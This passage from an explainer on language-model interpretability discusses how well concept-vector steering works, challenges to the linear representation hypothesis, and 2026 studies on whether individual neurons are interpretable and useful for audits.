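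Suppose a model gives "green" a 10 percent probability of being the next word, "blue" 60 percent and "red" 30 percent. Raising only the logit for "green" increases its probability at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If "green" started at 0.1 percent, the rate would be only about 0.001. Raising only the logit for "blue" lowers the probability of "green" at a rate of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

Shafran and Geva tested this on four language models with 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of web text. They added a concept's difference-of-means vector at one of the last eight tokens and recorded the change in the concept's probability at the end. For each factor, they then compared the top quarter of cases with the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. When alignment was low, adding the vector could make the concept less likely.

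Adding a concept vector can also have the largest effect some distance before the word the model is about to write. In the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", adding the vector for "green" at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the final position. The final position had more than three times the capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word.

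Capacity helps explain the results for probes in AxBench. Each model's output responded mainly to movement in a small set of directions, out of several thousand. The median size of this set ranged from about 23 to 47 across models. Difference-of-means vectors had 26 percent more capacity than probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the directions with the most capacity, median steering scores rose by 17 percent (Llama) to 118 percent (Gemma), while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. The restricted probes often did about as well as the difference of means, which needs no such restriction.

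They also found that when a push left the text fluent, about 94.5 percent of the probability it added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5 percent. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that 2.5 percent is 3,200 tokens, so this limit still leaves many possible tokens. Random vectors behaved the same way, so the limit comes mostly from the context.

The most serious result for concept vectors is that the best direction for a concept varied between contexts, with cosine similarities below 0.2 in most of the models. Part of this variation may come from the measure, since different sentences allow different words for the same concept. But it also means that a few successful demonstrations of steering don't show how a vector behaves in other contexts. Counting signs over many inputs, as TCAV does, would reveal a vector that promotes its concept in some contexts and suppresses it in others.

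### Whether concepts are directions

Adding *αv* to an activation assumes that a concept has one direction and that a larger *α* means more of it. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) constructs counterexamples in ordinary language models. One vector steered a model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending only on *α*. In another experiment, two vectors each steered a model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

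Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that a difference of means for "flattery" would represent a different concept at twice the strength. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that averages of activations are no more natural than trained vectors. Even if that is true, researchers can measure how often ordinary concept vectors behave this way by testing each one at several strengths, and the counterexamples are a good reason to do so. They also show that a derivative may not predict the effect of a large change to the activations.

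Research on neurons raises a different challenge. In a language model, a neuron is a unit that computes a single number from the activation. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons one at a time, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads the concepts across its neurons in overlapping combinations. If so, a concept is more likely to correspond to a direction than to any single neuron.

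In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90 percent of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7 percent or so had two related jobs. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata warns that the new figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

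In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a related model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. The few strong activations account for most of the model's predictive performance, which makes it easier to study. But when inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons in total as the smallest, even though it needed a smaller share of its neurons for each token (21.5 percent compared with 37.9 percent).

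In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but the neuron promoted the word "John" in both cases.

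Older image networks may be different. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that directions that capture the most variation gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than single neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier.

Concept directions are still useful despite these findings. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running activation, so an interpretable neuron also supplies a concept direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), these vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

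Example sets and neurons are therefore useful for different parts of an audit. Someone who wants to know about "flattery" needs examples of it, because no single neuron may match what that person means by the word. Comparing the resulting vector with the vectors of well-understood neurons could then reveal unwanted additions such as writing style, much as the largest entries did for the timestamp. An auditor could also look through neurons for concepts that nobody thought to test, then use examples to check whether the neurons' descriptions are right, since the automatic description of the "John" neuron didn't mention John.
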